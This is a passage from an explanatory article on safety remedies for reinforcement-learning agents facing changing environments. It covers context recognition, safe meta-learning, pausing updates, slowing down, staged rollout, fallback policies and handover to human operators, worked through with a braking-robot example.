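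The gains carried over to roads outside Tomashevskiy's main benchmark. For example, collisions fell from 6.18% to 0.49% at an intersection and from 7.94% to 0.35% on a racetrack. The table probably swaps the merging and highway results, since the highway row equals the average of the detailed merging results. Either way, collisions fell by at least 87% on every type of road. Each result comes from only three random seeds.

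An agent can also recover faster if it prepares a policy for the conditions it forecasts. In a small grid world, Lee and colleagues moved the goal to a new place at step 10,000. An ordinary learner had still not found the best route by the end of the run, while one that extrapolated the value of each action into the future found it shortly after step 15,000. Even so, 5,000 steps would be far too long for a robot in danger.

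### Recognising contexts instead of relearning them

When old contexts return, the agent can keep a separate policy for each one and only has to recognise which applies. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Time-Varying Systems* (Hamadanian, Schwarzkopf and colleagues, 2022) tested this on a simulated web service with request patterns from a real one. When a server is slow to answer, the agent can send a duplicate request to another server. Duplicates speed up slow requests but add load, so the best waiting time before sending one depends on how busy the service is.

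The researchers identified the request pattern from how often jobs arrived and how large they were, two features they knew mattered. When patterns lasted long enough for an agent to overfit to one of them, separate policies clearly beat a single policy. When patterns changed a thousand times faster, a single policy given the two features did as well as separate policies, because it encountered all the patterns while learning. Even misidentifying the pattern 10% of the time did not noticeably hurt performance.

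A general-purpose change detector did much worse. It needs each pattern to last for some minimum time, and on a real record with quick, abrupt changes it started new policies more or less at random. For safety, it is therefore worth identifying the few measurements that reveal the context before trying a general method. The library doesn't help when a pattern is new, so the agent has to explore, which means trying bad actions as well as good ones.

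Safe meta-learning also tries to keep agents safe in new contexts. Meta-learning trains an agent on many contexts so that it needs little data to adjust to another. In an early method, Chen and colleagues combined two models of how the world responds to the agent's actions. The first is fixed and comes from a simulator without disturbances. The second predicts the first model's errors from the current episode so far, without updating its weights. The agent avoids plans that either model predicts to be unsafe, so it has some protection before the second model has seen enough data.

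The tests used a cart that has to balance a pole of unknown length and weight, and a simulated robot arm that brings medicine to a patient's mouth without touching the patient. Also requiring safety under the fixed model considerably reduced violations, especially early in training, with little loss of reward. The method also had fewer violations than a meta-learner that updated its parameters at every step. The remaining violations occurred mostly when the length and weights in the cart task were furthest from those in the simulator, and when the patient's head moved forward quickly in the arm task.

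These tests changed the context only at the start of an episode, so they don't show what happens when the patient changes speed partway through. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026) surveys a newer family of methods in which the agent also adapts from its recent history without changing its weights. Such an agent still has to gather evidence after a switch, so it needs a margin or a shield in the meantime.

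### Pausing learning

An agent can also adapt too much. If it trains towards a forecast of the future, each update moves its policy closer to conditions that have not arrived yet. Lee and colleagues give the example of a recommendation system that expects a user's taste to change but doesn't know when. The system loses reward before the change if it adapts too early, and after the change if it adapts too late. Pausing the updates keeps the policy partway between one suited to the current taste and one suited to the expected taste.

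Lee and colleagues split each period into a phase when the agent updates its policy and a phase when it holds the policy still, and derive an upper limit on the lost reward. The limit is lowest with no pause if the environment doesn't change, but their analysis supports pausing updates if it does, and for longer if the environment is more uncertain during the updating phase.

Part of this advantage comes from how the upper limit on loss measures change in the environment. At every step, it adds all the change since the current phase began, so the count returns to zero when the pause begins. Suppose the reward jumps once, halfway through a period of six steps. If the agent updates for all six steps, the jump counts three times. If it updates for four and then pauses for two, the jump counts once, although the environment is the same. The experiments are better evidence, because a lower upper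 limit doesn't prove a smaller loss. In simulations of running and swimming robots, updating all the time did not reliably earn the most reward.

Whether a pause is safe depends largely on which process pauses. If the braking robot stopped updating its friction estimate for two seconds at μ = 0.4, its ratio would rise from 0.95 to 1.9 by the end of the pause. A slower process that retrains the driving policy could safely pause for much longer, as long as the estimate and the gap kept adjusting. Pausing therefore remedies unstable learning but makes things worse when the agent is already behind.

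### Less exposure to the change

Slowing down often has the same effect as widening the margin. If the braking robot keeps its gap of 21.2 m at μ = 0.3 but slows from 10 to 9.1 m/s, the gap becomes 1.5 times its stopping distance and the ratio falls from 2.3 to 0.43. The trip takes about 10% longer, and a collision would be less violent. This works only if the robot keeps its gap as it slows. If it goes back to 1.25 times the new stopping distance, the ratio returns to 2.3, because the robot tolerates the same error in friction as before.

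For software agents, the equivalent is a limit on how much they can do while they may be out of date. An agent that approves 20 payments a second and needs three minutes to learn a new rule makes 3,600 decisions under the old one. If the agent were limited to one payment a second whenever a change was suspected, it would make 180. Customers would have to wait, and the limit would help only if something detected the change early in those three minutes.

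Operators can sometimes slow the change. For example, a company that updates its agents' tools can release one change at a time and keep the old version running until the agents have passed a test on the new one. The ratio is proportional to the rate of change, so spreading the same drift over twice the time halves the ratio.

Staged deployment also limits exposure, by letting a new agent make only the decisions where mistakes do little harm. Hamadanian and colleagues used this approach in simulated video streaming, where the agent chooses the picture quality of each short piece of video, and playback stalls if the quality is too high for the network. At first a simple rule made the riskier choices, and the agent gained control over them step by step. It could learn about these choices before it was allowed to make them, because the researchers knew how the playback buffer worked and could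 calculate what a risky choice would have led to.

A staged rollout reveals only problems that occur during the stages. For example, a delivery robot that starts in one quiet district in June and covers the whole city by September will not have driven on ice.

### Letting a simpler program take over

A default policy can take over while an agent can't be trusted. In the web service, Hamadanian and colleagues had a default policy take control whenever any server's queue grew beyond 50 requests. The default policy stopped sending duplicates until every queue was below 3, then gave control back to the agent. The large gap between the two limits matters because returning control at 49 could have made it switch back and forth every few moments. This safeguard kept response times bounded during learning, when they could otherwise have grown without limit.

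The safeguard works well for two reasons. Queue length is easy to measure and reveals trouble whatever its cause, so the agent doesn't have to identify the new context first. Stopping the duplicates also reduces the load in any context. But if the original requests alone exceeded the servers' capacity, the queues would keep growing under the default policy too, and the agent would never regain control.

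Many systems lack a default that is safe everywhere. Braking is a good fallback on a dry road but may cause a skid on ice, and Waymo's cars added to the gridlock by stopping. A fallback therefore needs the same tests as the agent, in the contexts where it would take over. It also has to start before the danger becomes unavoidable. Once the braking robot is 8 m behind another vehicle on a road where it needs 12.7 m to stop, no fallback can guarantee that it will do so in time.

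### Handing over to a person

A person may understand a situation that the agent has never met, but handing over control takes time, which has to be counted like a sensor delay. With a step size of 0.5, the braking robot's warning came two seconds after its true ratio passed 1. If a remote operator needs five seconds to take over (an assumed figure), the robot has to forecast at least seven seconds ahead for the operator to be in control by the time the ratio passes 1.

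The forecast has to allow for slow takeovers as well as average ones. If one operator in twenty needs 12 seconds to take over, it has to reach 14 seconds ahead to cover that case. Friction falls by 0.28 in that time, and a forecast based on a few noisy readings is not much use that far ahead. An organisation should therefore time its own operators from the alarm to the first correct action, while they are doing whatever they normally do between alarms, and plan for the slow cases.

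The operator also needs to know what has changed. A person who sees only a camera image of a wet road can't judge its friction any better than the robot can, and may have less experience of driving in the rain. The X-15's pilot had just come out of a spin when the oscillation began, and he had only 17 seconds to work out what was wrong before the aircraft broke up.

Handing over to a person works better when the agent can wait safely. For example, an agent that schedules tomorrow's production can stop and ask. But there must be enough people to answer all the agents that may ask at once, as the San Francisco power cut showed.

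### Choosing a remedy

Most agents can meet all three kinds of change, so they need some protection against each:

| Kind of change | Example for the braking robot | First remedy | What comes too late or does little |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | Steady rain | A wider margin or a lower speed, adjusted to the ratio | Retraining during the drift |
| Switch that someone can forecast | A bridge that is known to be wet | A tested policy for the new context, in force before the switch | Waiting for the first readings |
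| Unforeseen switch | A patch of ice around a corner | A margin and speed that are already safe | A shield that tightens only when the forecast ratio rises |

The following order puts the protection that can't wait first:

1. Take the worst sudden change that is reasonably likely and assume that the agent doesn't respond until its recovery time is over. If it would be unsafe in that time, lower its speed, widen its margin or limit its actions until it would not be. To cover a sudden fall in friction from 0.8 to 0.3 with its usual dry-road gap of 8.0 m, the braking robot would have to drive at 6.8 m/s.
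2. For drifts, calculate the ratio where the margin is smallest. If it is above the warning threshold, widen the margin first, because a small increase can have a large effect. If that costs too much, improve the sensors or slow down.
3. For switches that someone can forecast, prepare and test a policy for each new context. Put it in force early enough to allow for errors in the forecast's timing, and keep the old policy for when the old context returns.
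4. Choose a fallback and test it in the new contexts. Measure how long it takes to gain control, and do the same for any person who is supposed to take over.
5. Repeat the test of recovery with all of this in place. If the agent still can't stay within its safety limit, keep it out of those conditions.
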